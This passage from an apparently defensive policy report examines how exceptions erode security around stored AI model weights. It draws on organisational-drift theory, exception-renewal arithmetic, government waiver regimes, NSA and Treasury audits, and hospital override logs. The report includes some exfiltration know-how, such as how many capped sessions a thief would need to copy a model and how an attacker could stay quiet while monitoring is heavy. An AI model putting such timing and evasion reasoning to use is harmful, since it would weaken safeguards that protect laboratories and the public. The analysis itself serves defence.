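The drift is hard to notice in a system with several layers of defence, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Whether the breach is dangerous depends on what people elsewhere have done to their own layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the ship's operation had each tried to cut costs, and none of them could see the combined effect.

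The same could happen around a Weight Enclave. Suppose the operations team raises the outbound cap because large results take days to arrive. The security team is short of staff, so it lets a custodian approve sessions before his vetting is complete. The researchers keep a session open overnight because setting up a new one takes an hour. Each team can reasonably argue that the other safeguards make its shortcut harmless, but a thief who gets into the overnight session can now send out more data, and the custodian approving sessions has not been fully vetted.

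Rasmussen's model therefore predicts that safeguards will weaken even if nobody requests an exception or cites a clean record. They should weaken more where following them takes more effort, so a laboratory that cut the time for signing a program from six hours to one should see fewer shortcuts than one that only reminded its staff of the rules.

However, the model is a diagram whose pressures have no units, so it can't predict how fast a laboratory would drift or how close to the limit it already is. It is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that any organisation that stays safe had strong enough safety campaigns. Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the same selection problem as Vaughan's. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the diagram into a computer simulation and reproduced the behaviour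 he described. This shows that his assumptions are consistent with each other and produce drift, but not that real organisations behave this way.

### The compliance budget

Rasmussen treats effort as one pressure among several, but Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) centre their theory of workplace computer security on it. In *The compliance budget*, they argue that employees follow security rules up to a threshold, after which their compliance declines. An organisation should therefore manage its staff's willingness to comply like a financial budget and spend it where it matters most. They expect that spending it on trivial rules will limit how well the organisation's other security measures work.

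The burden an employee perceives uses up the budget, and it matters more than the burden someone else could measure. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of SoS-VO slides on the theory, lists physical and mental effort along with delays, failures and restarts in the employee's main work. These burdens add up across tasks, so a rule that would be tolerable by itself can exhaust an employee's patience.

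Suppose a researcher will tolerate ten hours of security work and waiting per week. Access checks and training take two hours, and each signed graph takes three hours of preparation and idle time. Two graphs a week bring her to eight hours, but a third would bring her to eleven. If the company adds an hour of travel paperwork, which has nothing to do with the enclave, she can still manage two graphs, but with one hour to spare instead of two. Another hour and a half of unrelated rules would put the second graph over her limit.

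In an ordinary office she might then copy a file to her own laptop. In an enclave where the chips won't run unsigned code, she can't ignore the rule, so she would probably ask for an exception or persuade someone to keep a copy of the model under weaker protection. The theory therefore predicts that requests for eager access will come from the teams with the heaviest total security burden, and that removing pointless rules elsewhere in the company will reduce them. It explains less about the people who approve the requests, though they could also run out of patience after reading many risk analyses in a month.

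A weakness of the theory is that nobody can see an employee's threshold until she has crossed it, so the theory can explain either compliance or a violation after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to measure the burden first and predict who will stop complying. *Comply or die is dead* provides some supporting evidence. It analysed interviews with 126 employees about why they did not follow security policies and pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work. But the study shares two authors with *The compliance budget*, and people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame the rule. Staff who know that a foreign state is trying to steal the model may also tolerate a much greater burden than ordinary office workers do.

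### When the rule is at fault

Some departures from a rule are improvements, so not all three theories should be read as accounts of decay. Rasmussen points out that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by doing exactly what their rules require. Even in nuclear power stations, where procedures are strict, he found operators' violations "quite rational" given their workload and the time available. The people who write a rule usually consider one task in isolation from the others that workers are doing at the same time.

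A laboratory's ban on interactive code could be a bad rule in this sense, at least in some cases. If engineers request a session every week to read the same twenty numbers from a failing run, the ban wastes time and adds little security. Reviewers should then sign a program that reads those numbers, because refusing the requests would only use up more of the engineers' patience.

Sensible and dangerous adaptations are hard to tell apart near a deadline, because both save time and neither has caused visible harm. One test is to propose the adaptation as a permanent rule for every team and have someone who doesn't depend on the delayed project review it. The program that reads twenty numbers would probably pass, but unrestricted interactive access probably would not. Approvers who would reject such access as a permanent rule should hesitate to approve it every week as an exception.

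### How renewals add up

Exceptions can become the norm without any increase in requests. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the long-run average number of exceptions open at once equals the rate at which the laboratory grants them multiplied by their average duration. For example, a laboratory that grants 24 seven-day exceptions a year accumulates 168 exception-days, which means an average of 0.46 exceptions are open at a time (168/365).

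Now suppose the laboratory renews half of all expiring exceptions for another seven days, including those it has already renewed. Half of all exceptions then get a second week, a quarter get a third, and so on. The average length is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2 weeks, so an average of 0.92 exceptions are open at any time. In general, if the laboratory renews a share *p* of expiring exceptions, the average length is 7/(1 − *p*) days. If it renews 90%, the average length is 70 days, and an average of 4.6 exceptions are open.

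If exceptions are granted independently at random times, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − e^(−*N*), where *N* is the average number open.

| Share of expiring exceptions renewed | Average length | Average number open | Time with at least one open | Approvals signed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 0.46 | 37% | 24 |
| 50% | 14 days | 0.92 | 60% | 48 |
| 80% | 35 days | 2.3 | 90% | 120 |
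| 90% | 70 days | 4.6 | 99% | 240 |

The laboratory receives 24 new requests a year in every row. The ban holds without exception for 63% of the year with no renewals, but for only about four days with a 90% renewal rate. Without renewals, the laboratory would have to grant ten times as many exceptions to weaken the ban this much, and somebody would surely notice. With renewals, a manager who sees only the number of new exceptions would report no change. The person signing the renewals wouldn't notice much either, because each one looks like one more week for a team that already has access.

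The number of open exceptions also rises faster at high renewal rates. Raising the rate from zero to 50% adds about half an open exception, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds more than two. A laboratory that already renews most of its exceptions would therefore have far fewer open if it refused a few more renewals.

Renewals would also help a patient thief. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, copying a finished one-terabyte model takes 35 eight-hour sessions. If the thief can use one session on each day an exception is open, he needs about 95 days with no renewals, 58 days with a 50% renewal rate and 35 days with a 90% renewal rate.

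Each theory explains why one of the model's inputs might rise. Beautement and colleagues would expect a heavier security burden to increase the number of requests. On Rasmussen's account, teams would ask for renewals because going back to signed programs takes them time. Vaughan's account suggests that approvers would agree because the previous week went well. The numbers in the model are invented, and real ones have to come from sources such as audits of overdue exceptions and hospital records of how often staff override access controls.

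The model does not account for requests bunching before deadlines. If the 24 grants came in four groups of six, each just before a release, and the laboratory renewed none of them, the average number open would still be 0.46. But no exceptions would be open for 92% of the year, and six would be open at once for the rest. This is better for the ban overall but worse in the week before a release, when reviewers have the least time to watch six sessions. Renewals might also be rarer, since the reason for the exception disappears after the release.

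The model also leaves out precedent. A team that sees neighbouring teams working interactively may ask to do the same. If every two grants led to one more, the original 24 grants a year would grow to 48, and the average number open would double in every row of the table. Finally, the model gives every exception the same chance of renewal, regardless of age. If approvers become more relaxed with every uneventful week, as Vaughan's account implies, old exceptions would be the hardest to close, and a few could stay open for years.

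### Why a clean record says little about theft

An approver considering a renewal will naturally ask whether the last session did any harm. For weight theft, the answer is nearly worthless.

NASA could usually inspect the booster seals after a flight because Thiokol's casings were meant for reuse and crews recovered them from the sea. The boosters from the fourth flight were lost at sea, and the Commission's table lists the condition of their seals as unknown. After an emergency session, a laboratory usually has a similar gap in its knowledge. It can't tell whether someone copied the weights, because copying leaves the originals in place and a government that stole a model to use for research would have every reason to keep quiet.

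How much a clean record proves depends on the chance of noticing a theft. If a thief takes data in a share *q* of sessions and the laboratory notices each theft with probability *d*, the chance that it notices no thefts in *n* sessions is (1 − *qd*)^*n*. After 100 sessions with no thefts noticed, a laboratory that would notice every theft can rule out a theft rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If it would notice only one theft in ten, it can rule out only rates above about 30%. If it would notice only one in a hundred, it would have a 37% chance of a clean record even if a thief had taken data in every session.

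This calculation is probably too favorable to the laboratory, because it treats thefts as independent accidents. Unlike an O-ring, an attacker can change his behavior when he is being watched. He might steal nothing during the first twenty sessions, while several people are checking every command, and start once the laboratory has cited those clean sessions as grounds for lighter monitoring.

A clean record is some evidence about harms other than covert theft. If 100 sessions have passed without a corrupted checkpoint or a crashed run, the engineers are probably competent and their tools reasonably stable. People might also notice a careless leak, as they did when Meta's LLaMA weights appeared on BitTorrent. But an approver can easily mistake evidence that the engineers are careful for evidence that nobody is stealing the weights.

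Even visible evidence is easy to misread. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. Across all flights, according to the Rogers Commission, only three of the 20 at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer had heat damage to the seals, compared with all four at 63 degrees or colder. A laboratory that can't tell which of its access sessions leaked weights can't make this comparison.

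Rasmussen writes that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and he prefers to make the limits of safe work visible to the people near them. A laboratory could do some of this by having testers try to smuggle harmless data out of real sessions without warning the monitors. If the monitors catch two of 20 attempts, the laboratory has a rough estimate of *d* and knows to give its clean record little weight. The estimate would still be optimistic, because it covers only the methods the testers know, and the attackers SL5 is meant to stop would probably know others.

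## Waivers in classified and regulated computing, and what audits found

US government agencies have granted exceptions to computer security rules for decades. They run systems that hold secrets or move money, and they have written procedures for operating those systems when they can't meet every rule. Auditors check whether people followed those procedures, so the record doesn't depend entirely on what the agencies choose to disclose. Many of the rules come from the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft adapts, so they are a likely model for any exception procedure a laboratory writes.

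### Classified systems

Suppose the operators of a classified system need a diagnostic program that isn't on its approved list. The manager who owns the system requests it, and her security staff describe the risk and propose a compensating control, such as running the program on one isolated machine and logging every command. An *authorizing official*, a senior manager who formally accepts risk on the organisation's behalf, then decides. He can refuse or grant an *authorization with conditions*, which lets the system operate if its owner fixes certain weaknesses by certain dates.

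The owner enters those weaknesses in a *plan of action and milestones*, a list of everything still to be fixed. Each entry gives the weakness, the office responsible, the resources needed and the date the fix is due. The list lets an organisation run a system while openly acknowledging its weaknesses. If a fix misses its due date, the entry becomes overdue, but the system normally keeps running.

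The Defense Department's 2014 instruction on risk management set stricter terms for serious weaknesses. If a high-risk weakness could not be fixed immediately, the system could run only if the mission depended on it and the chief information officer of the responsible service or agency gave permission. The authorizing official had to review the decision within six months. After a year, the chief information officer had to give permission again, so the authorizing official, who was closer to the work, could not extend the exception alone.

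An authorizing official is usually also responsible for the mission that the system supports. NIST's guidance favours this because someone who has to live with the consequences of refusing will weigh the risk against a real need. But that responsibility also gives the official a reason to approve. Mulloy was in a similar position at NASA, where he ran the booster project and could waive his own launch constraint. At an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be a head of research deciding whether her own researchers may open a live session.

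Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets construction standards for the secure rooms where American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material. The head of an agency can waive a standard, for example if an old building's walls can't be rebuilt, and the agency then adds guards or alarms to compensate. Agencies normally have to accept each other's accredited rooms, but they don't have to accept one with a waiver. A waiver therefore makes a room less useful for as long as it lasts, because other agencies can refuse to use the room.

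### Civilian agencies and cloud services

Civilian agencies work under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). The law requires each agency to run a security programme that protects its systems in proportion to the risk, and to follow NIST's standards, according to *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The procedure for exceptions is much the same as for classified systems, with an authorizing official and a plan of action and milestones.

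White House budget office guidance from the early 2000s lets an agency record a delay in one of these plans but not overwrite the original due date. If an agency promised to fix a weakness by March 2024 and now promises December 2026, the entry shows a delay of 33 months. Without the original date, it would show only a future deadline. A laboratory that renews exceptions a week at a time could also keep the original date on each one, so that the person signing a renewal would see how old the exception was.

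Agencies can also tailor the NIST controls to their systems. An agency that removes a control this way has changed the rule, so the missing control never appears on a list of things to fix.

Under FedRAMP, the federal programme for vetting cloud services, the company asking for an exception has a commercial interest in getting it, and the agency that wants to use the service accepts the risk. For most of its history, FedRAMP gave companies 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one, and companies updated their lists of open weaknesses every month. A company that could not fix a weakness without breaking its service could apply for a deviation called an operational requirement, which could stay open indefinitely. FedRAMP did not accept this for high-risk weaknesses, so the company first had to reduce the risk by other means.

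### The electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the security of the continent's power grid. Some requirements in these standards do not apply during a "CIP Exceptional Circumstance". *CIP Exceptional Circumstances* (Folkerth, 2018) reprints the definition from the NERC glossary. The situation must affect safety or the reliability of the grid, and it must involve at least one of the listed conditions. These include a risk of injury or death, a natural disaster, civil unrest, a cyber attack that requires emergency assistance, and an imminent or existing failure of hardware, software or equipment.

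Suppose a flood damages a substation, and the only repair crew nearby has not completed the usual background checks. The utility can declare an exceptional circumstance and let the crew in without an outside official's permission. The exception ends with the emergency, and an auditor can check the declaration later. CIP-003-8 requires the utility's security policy to set out in advance how it will declare and respond to such circumstances (myctrl.tools, *CIP-003-8 1.2.6*).

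| Exception | Who asks | Who accepts the risk | Substitute safeguard | When it ends | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense system with a high-risk weakness (2014 terms) | System owner | Authorizing official, with the chief information officer's permission | Set case by case | Review within six months, new permission after a year | Organisations that rely on the authorization |
| Secure facility under ICD 705 | Office that needs the facility | Head of the intelligence agency | Guards, alarms or similar, set case by case | Often when someone rebuilds the facility | Other agencies, which may decline to use it |
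| Cloud service under FedRAMP | Cloud company | Customer agency | Set case by case | After 30, 90 or 180 days, unless a deviation applies | Customer agencies, through monthly updates |
| Grid emergency under CIP | Utility's own staff | The utility | Set by the utility's response plan | When the emergency ends | Auditors, afterwards |

### Listed grounds and open discretion

The grid's approach limits the reasons for an exception, while the other regimes mostly limit who may grant one. An auditor can therefore check whether a flood cited by a utility happened, but can rarely say that an authorizing official was wrong to decide that a mission justified the risk. For the official's decision, the auditor can check that the right person signed and that the file contains an analysis.

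When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first mandatory CIP standards for the power grid in 2008, it told NERC to remove language that let utilities rely on "reasonable business judgment" or accept a risk. A utility could save money by accepting a risk that would fall largely on its neighbours, since a failure on one part of the grid can spread. An AI laboratory has the same incentive if a stolen model would harm people outside the company.

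The list of conditions is broad. NERC's definition covers the listed conditions "or similar" ones, and *CIP Definitions* (2017), from Alberta's grid operator AESO, keeps that phrase. The list also includes an "existing hardware failure", which is common in AI training. The engineers on Meta's OPT-175B had one about every 14 hours, so a laboratory that copied the list word for word would almost always have grounds for an exception. The definition is restrictive mainly because the situation must also affect safety or reliability, which a late product release would not.

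Folkerth, a consultant at one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, also appears to rule out situations caused by a lack of planning. His example is a utility that leaves too little time to complete a vulnerability assessment. A similar case is a researcher who knew for months that her test needed a signed program and asks for a live session in the last week. A rule against self-inflicted emergencies would exclude her request, although someone would have to judge whether she could have foreseen the problem.

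A list can also grow without anyone misusing it. In 2017, NERC asked the industry whether to extend the exception to further requirements, including a background check within the last seven years for people with access to critical systems. NERC's *2016-02 Modifications to CIP Standards* (2017) records 51 sets of responses from about 97 companies. The proposal might have been sensible, since a utility may need outside help after a storm. But companies had to explain their views in a public consultation, whereas an authorizing official can gradually grant waivers more readily without consulting anyone.

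A fixed list of grounds for emergency access will miss some real emergencies. It is therefore more suitable where refusing a session would mostly waste time and money, as seems to be the case for training faults, than where refusal could lead to deaths.

### Remediation lists and missed dates

The rules above rely on people eventually fixing the weaknesses on their lists. The National Security Agency (NSA) had strong reasons to do so after its contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. The agency drew up 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, and its director asked for all 40 to be complete by June 2015. That month, the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34.

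The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported on seven of the initiatives in August 2016. It chose these seven because they covered high-risk areas, mainly the powers of system administrators, who can change how a computer works and often read whatever it holds. The NSA had effectively implemented two, partly implemented two and not effectively implemented three. The office attributed the failures to the lack of a strategy for carrying out the initiatives and determining when they were complete.

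The NSA had reported six initiatives as unfinished, and the five shortfalls could all have been among them, so these numbers don't prove that it misled Congress. NSA officials said the director had extended the deadline for eight initiatives, but the inspectors found that the documents the officials provided didn't support this.

A gap at the Treasury lasted far longer. Federal law requires the department to withhold money from payments to people who owe certain debts to the government. The Treasury inspector general's audit *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) found that the department's international payment system had not checked any payments against the debtor database since the system started in early 2004. Officials said the system lacked the capability and that they intended to add it. In a sample covering three agencies and two separate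 months, more than 13,000 payments worth over $18 million went to people with recorded debts. Some of those debts were not eligible for withholding, so the loss was smaller than that total.

Nobody seems to have granted the Treasury an exception for the 22 years. Its system could not follow the rule, but payments had to go out, so the work continued. This resembles Rasmussen's drift more than Vaughan's waivers, because no official had to decide each month that the gap was still acceptable. It is also a debt-collection failure at a civilian agency, so it is weak evidence of how long intelligence officers or researchers would tolerate a security gap. Neither case provides a general rate of overdue items, but both show that a known weakness can remain for years when fixing it has no enforced deadline.

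### Two-person controls at the NSA

The NSA's measures after the Snowden leaks included a rule that two authorized people must be present in data centres and machine rooms. This physical form of dual authorization was meant to stop a lone insider from doing what Snowden had done.

Three years after the leaks, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the control was only partly in place. Staff followed consistent procedures for deciding who could enter the rooms, but inspectors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites they visited: NSA Texas, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. The NSA also lacked guidance on who should hold the keys. Someone who got into a room, or one of two people whose partner was not watching, could have reached equipment that the rules required to be locked.

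Other parts of the programme had similar gaps. Extra authentication for system administrators did not cover everyone in the high-risk groups. The agency had identified its privileged users but had not effectively reduced their number. It had not reduced the number of people allowed to move data with removable media, and its technology for monitoring privileged users was incomplete. The agency agreed with every recommendation, but the inspectors judged that its replies did not fully address them.

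FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) covered the report after the government declassified parts of it. In 2018, the NSA's own inspector general found, in a public report on the six months to March of that year, that two-person access controls for data centres and equipment rooms were still not properly in place, almost five years after the leaks.

The four sites were not a random sample, and the public version of the 2016 report leaves out many details, so the share of NSA data centres with these problems is unknown. The reports also don't say whether anyone exploited the gaps. They do show that a security-minded organisation with money, motive and congressional attention took more than four years to reliably enforce two-person access to a room. A laboratory shouldn't expect to improvise two-person control of live sessions in the week it first needs such a session.

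Two-person control can work well when the second person has something definite to check. Agencies send payment requests to the Treasury through the Secure Payment System, where one official enters a group of payments and another examines and certifies it. The certifying officer can read the whole request before approving it, whereas the second person in a live session has to understand each command as fast as the first person types.

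### Expedited access to Treasury payment systems

The best-documented recent case of expedited access comes from the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes about 88% of federal payments. On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order and told agencies to set up DOGE teams. The next day, the Treasury hired Marko Elez, a software engineer. The bureau planned for him to spend four to six weeks studying its payment systems and looking for ways to reduce fraud.

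Gioeli (2025), one of the bureau's deputy commissioners, conceded in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* that the bureau had never before given one person such broad access to so many systems. He listed the risks as disruption of payments, exposure of sensitive data and misuse by an insider. The staff therefore designed compensating controls, and GAO later compared many of them with what had happened.

| Safeguard promised | What happened |
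|---|---|
| Elez would connect only through a monitored bureau laptop that could block storage devices | The laptop kept logs and blocked a USB device he plugged in |
| He would be able to read data but not change it | His account for one payment system had permission to change data from January 31 to February 1 |
| No Treasury data would leave the laptop | On January 30, he emailed payment data on more than 350 people to another agency |
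| Software would raise an alert if he tried to send sensitive data | The bureau had not set the software to catch such data going to other federal agencies |
| He would receive instructions on handling data | A briefing took place, but the bureau had no record of the topics, and he never completed the required security training |

Some of these failures happened because a later check relied on an earlier one that an exception had skipped. Staff let Elez into the payment systems without a signed copy of the security rules because he had a laptop, and bureau employees had to sign the rules before they could get one. But Elez was a Treasury employee who had not gone through the bureau's normal hiring process, so he had received his laptop without signing them.

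The training rule failed differently, because its deadline was too late. According to GAO, the bureau argued that Elez did not have to finish his training because new users had 60 days to complete it and he left sooner. He resigned on February 6, after 16 days. Even if he had stayed for all six weeks of the project, he could have finished his work before the training was due. A grace period designed for permanent staff can exempt a temporary user from a safeguard. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it allowed 30 days for reviewing session logs but opened sessions that lasted a week.

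The error began with a confusing request. The person applying for Elez's access switched several times between read-only and read-write, and the last entry before approval asked for both. Treasury officials said the administrator misread what had been approved, but he had some reason to think he was following the request. GAO blamed the error partly on the lack of a check that the permission granted matched the one approved.

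With write access, someone using the account could have changed payment amounts directly in the database, bypassing the normal procedure in which one official enters a payment and another certifies it. Like other direct access, a live session on protected weights bypasses the procedures that normally guard them, so requiring two signatures on every ordinary program gives no protection against what happens in the session.

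Elez does not seem to have used the permission, or even to have known about it, but the official accounts disagree about when staff caught the error. Gioeli swore on February 11 that staff had discovered it on February 6, the day after a supervised session in which Elez had been able to change data. GAO and the Treasury's inspector general both found that staff had corrected it on February 1, before Elez first used the system. GAO relied on account logs, and Gioeli's investigation was still going on when he made his statement, so his later date is probably wrong. If so, a senior official with access to the bureau's records gave the wrong duration for a dangerous permission in a sworn statement five days after the engineer left.

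Gioeli also wrote that a preliminary review had found no sign that Elez shared payment data outside the US government. This was literally true, because the email had gone to the General Services Administration, a federal agency. Investigators found the email, which contained both a password-protected file and its password, when they examined the laptop after Elez left.

### The government's defence

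Nineteen states sued over the access. In *Opinion and Order*, issued on February 21, 2025, District Judge Jeannette Vargas (2025) temporarily barred the DOGE team from the payment data. She credited the career staff with doing their best, but found that "inexplicable urgency and time constraints" had made the process chaotic. When she asked why it had been rushed, the government's lawyer pointed to the president's executive orders. Vargas noted that the order creating DOGE gave agencies 30 days to form their teams, and wrote that deadlines the government had set for itself could not justify a flawed process. Many deadlines at AI laboratories are also self-imposed, although a competitor's release may add outside pressure.

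The government had a reasonable case on several points. The bureau identified the risks in advance and designed safeguards for them, some of which worked. It found no policy that barred political appointees from the systems, and GAO found no evidence that anyone had altered payment data. The bureau's privacy chief called the information in the email "low-risk" because it did not include Social Security numbers or birth dates, Fortune (2025) reported. The government argued in its *Memorandum of law in support of motion to dissolve the preliminary injunction* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2025) that it had by then documented appropriate hiring, vetting, training and mitigation for the whole team.

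The court largely accepted this later account. In April 2025, it allowed access again under specified conditions, after the government submitted 12 declarations totaling 54 pages. In May, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) repeated the court's April statement that the declarations "largely alleviate" its concerns. One declaration showed that a new team member had received the same vetting and training as other employees with access. The government appealed in July, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems* (2025).

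It is unclear whether the bureau would have tightened its procedure without the lawsuit. A later team member completed the normal checks, which suggests that the access did not require the shortcuts. The delay was about two months, much of it spent in court. No group like the 19 states has the right to sue a laboratory over a rushed session, and most people whom a stolen model might harm would never learn that the session took place.

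The case differs from emergency access to weights in other ways. The pressure came from a new administration rather than a failing computer, nobody has shown that a foreign state tried to exploit the access, and the data could not be copied and run like a model. The case is most useful as evidence about haste. The bureau had experienced staff and a written plan, yet within ten days of the plan's start it had missed several steps the plan depended on.

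### Two audits of one case

GAO published its audit in April 2026, and the Treasury's inspector general published a separate one in June. The two audits agree on most of the facts but give different impressions. GAO reported that the bureau had fully implemented five of the 14 controls GAO selected, although one of the 14 turned out not to apply. The inspector general concluded that controls were "generally adequate".

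Part of the difference comes from whom they studied. GAO examined the controls on a single employee with exceptional access. The inspector general checked 20 users who had access between October 2024 and February 2025, and found that the bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of them. His office's account of the missing rules form suggests that the twentieth was Elez. A 95% compliance rate can therefore be accurate even when the one user with exceptional access is poorly supervised.

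Such a figure could mislead a laboratory. If ten of its 400 users have emergency access and its auditors pick 20 users at random, there is about a 60% chance that they pick none of the ten. To learn how exceptions work, the auditors would have to examine all ten separately.

The auditors also disagreed on what counted as a failure. The inspector general called the mistaken write permission human error and did not make it a formal finding, because staff corrected it before anyone used it. GAO treated it as evidence of a missing check. The inspector general's approach is fairer to the staff, who noticed the error within a day, but GAO's is more useful for judging a procedure, because the bureau could not be sure the next mistake would also be harmless.

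Audits of this kind can't establish how often exceptions go wrong, because auditors can sample only the exceptions they know about and tend to go where somebody already suspects a problem. Agencies whose waivers expire on time are therefore less likely to be audited. Democratic members of Congress requested the GAO report after public controversy about DOGE, and Congress ordered the NSA audit after one of the worst leaks in the agency's history.

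Auditors also report more about missing steps than about harm. They can easily count unlocked racks and unsigned forms, but it is much harder to determine whether anyone copied a file from a rack, particularly years later. The Treasury auditors could say with some confidence that nobody had changed the payment data, because changes leave traces in the logs. They would have found it harder to rule out that someone had read data and remembered it, or photographed a screen.

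### Recorded exceptions and hidden workarounds

Security managers often defend exceptions by arguing that people will get around an absolute rule. A recorded exception at least has a named owner, a stated purpose and a date, and someone can watch the user. On this view, a laboratory that grants 24 sessions a year knows more about its risks than one that grants none but whose researchers quietly keep a copy of the model on a less protected network.

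The Treasury case supports this argument. Elez had his own account on a monitored laptop, so investigators could find his email and reconstruct when he had write permission. The DOGE team's leader, Thomas Krause, had only "over the shoulder" access, meaning he asked bureau staff to open a system and looked at their screen. This was safer in one respect, since he could not change anything himself, but the logs recorded the staff member's activity without linking it to him. The bureau could not tell GAO which systems he had seen. The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026), which criticises how the department handled the matters both audits covered, calls this a lack of controls.

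A laboratory could easily create the same blind spot. If a custodian types commands into the enclave while a researcher stands behind her and suggests them, the log will show only a fully vetted employee doing her normal work. The laboratory might not even count this as emergency access. To keep a useful record, it would have to log who asked for each command and who saw the output.

The Treasury's inspector general found that the bureau had no written procedure for changing users' access to the database behind its main payment system. An official explained that the staff generally understood how to do it. That may well have been true, but an auditor cannot check a decision against an unwritten procedure, and a new employee under pressure cannot look it up.

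This defence assumes, however, that refusing an exception leads to a workaround, and whether it does depends on how the rule is enforced. Employees can ignore a policy about email, but if the chips run only signed code, a researcher would need another route, such as moving the model. The laboratory could guard those few routes more closely. The argument for exceptions is therefore weaker where hardware enforces the ban than in offices, where most security managers learned it.

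Recording an exception can also make a poor substitute look adequate. In an online forum discussion about SL5, an anonymous commenter who claims past experience in formal security work recalled often telling organisations that only one measure would provide the assurance they wanted. The organisations would decline, usually adopt something far weaker, and then treat it as equivalent. The commenter gave no names or cases that anyone could check. An authorizing official reading a file would find it hard to tell a poor substitute from a good one, because both would appear under the same heading with a signature next to them.

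Records are most useful when they can require someone to make a decision. The NSA had a list of 40 initiatives with a due date, but it could not document who had agreed to extend eight of them. If a laboratory logs every exception but lets expired ones continue, the log provides good evidence for a future investigation but no added protection. When a computer controls the account, access can end automatically on the recorded date. Someone then has to make a new request to restore it, and the record shows who approved each request.

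## Hospital studies of emergency access and second-person checks

Government auditors mostly examine exceptions that somebody already suspects, but hospitals log every exception their staff make to the limits on access to patient records. Researchers can therefore count the exceptions and read the reasons for them. A record system typically lets a nurse open only the records of patients on her own ward. If a visitor collapses in the corridor, she can override the limit by entering a reason and read his record within seconds. The software logs her name, the time, her reason and which record she opened.

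In the United States, the security rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals and other organisations that hold electronic health information to have a procedure for obtaining what they need in an emergency. The rule lets them choose the method and doesn't limit how often staff may use it. It also requires them to record and examine activity in their systems. Some of the most detailed published counts of emergency access come from Norway and Portugal, where other laws have led to similar systems.

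### Overrides in Norwegian hospitals

Norwegian hospitals distinguish between emergency access and a general override. Staff should use emergency access only when a patient is in real danger. The general override is for lawful access that seems ordinary to the user but that no one anticipated when setting the permissions, such as when a doctor elsewhere phones with a question about a former patient. The usual safeguards on emergency access are modest, in that the user gives a reason, retypes her password and sees part of the record for a limited time.

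Lillian Røstad, a Norwegian computer scientist, studied the logs of eight hospitals in central Norway. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, reports that staff there used the general override 54,096 times in one month and emergency access 67 times, or about 800 general overrides for each use of emergency access. The general override accounted for 17% of all record views, and Hystad concludes that it could hardly be called an exception any more.

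The share of access that came through overrides depends on whether one counts views or patients' records. Hystad gives the 67 emergencies as 0.07% of views, which implies a total of about 96,000, but the 54,096 overrides, at 17%, imply about 318,000. The smaller total may be the number of patients. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which about 45% of users opened about half of 100,000 patient records by override. If it is the same study, overrides made up only a sixth of the views but exposed about half of the patients' records. The share of records exposed is the better measure of how well the limits protected patients.

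At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general override accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of the staff who used it most often didn't consciously choose a reason from the menu. Researchers also interviewed 17 frequent users. According to Hystad, about half found the override annoying, and the other half said one gets used to it.

Hystad obtained his own data from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway where about 6,600 people had accounts. In August and September 2013, they overrode the limits 33,577 times and gave these reasons:

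| Reason chosen | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for authorities, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Other non-emergency reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |

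### Permissions that did not fit the work

Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains why staff needed so many overrides. Care is often unpredictable and hard to translate into strict access rules, so she proposes fitting permissions to the process of treating a patient. A ward-based rule works while the patient is on that ward but fails when the case moves to another department or when someone has to answer a letter about the patient months later.

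The breakdown by job at Sørlandet supports her explanation. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months and made roughly a third of the total. Administrative officers averaged 43, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. A secretary who prepares documents for an insurer may have no current connection with the patient's treatment, so the system denies her access. Preparing the documents is part of her job, so she overrides the denial, and she will have to do so again for the next insurer.

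Sørlandet had already loosened its rules by then. In 2012, the hospital introduced a system that ties access to decisions about a patient's care. After staff complained that the overrides were cumbersome, it gave them wider permissions than it had originally wanted, but they still made almost 17,000 overrides a month. The users Hystad surveyed wanted more reasons in the menu because the true one was sometimes missing. They also listed choosing the wrong reason among the main problems.

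Curiosity is another possible explanation for the overrides. In the Norwegian surveys Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. A curious employee would pick a plausible reason from the menu, so nobody can tell from the log how many of the 10,031 quality checks took place. Still, poorly fitting permissions are probably the main cause, because they explain why administrative staff made so many more overrides than doctors, which curiosity doesn't. Hystad didn't check individual cases to confirm this.

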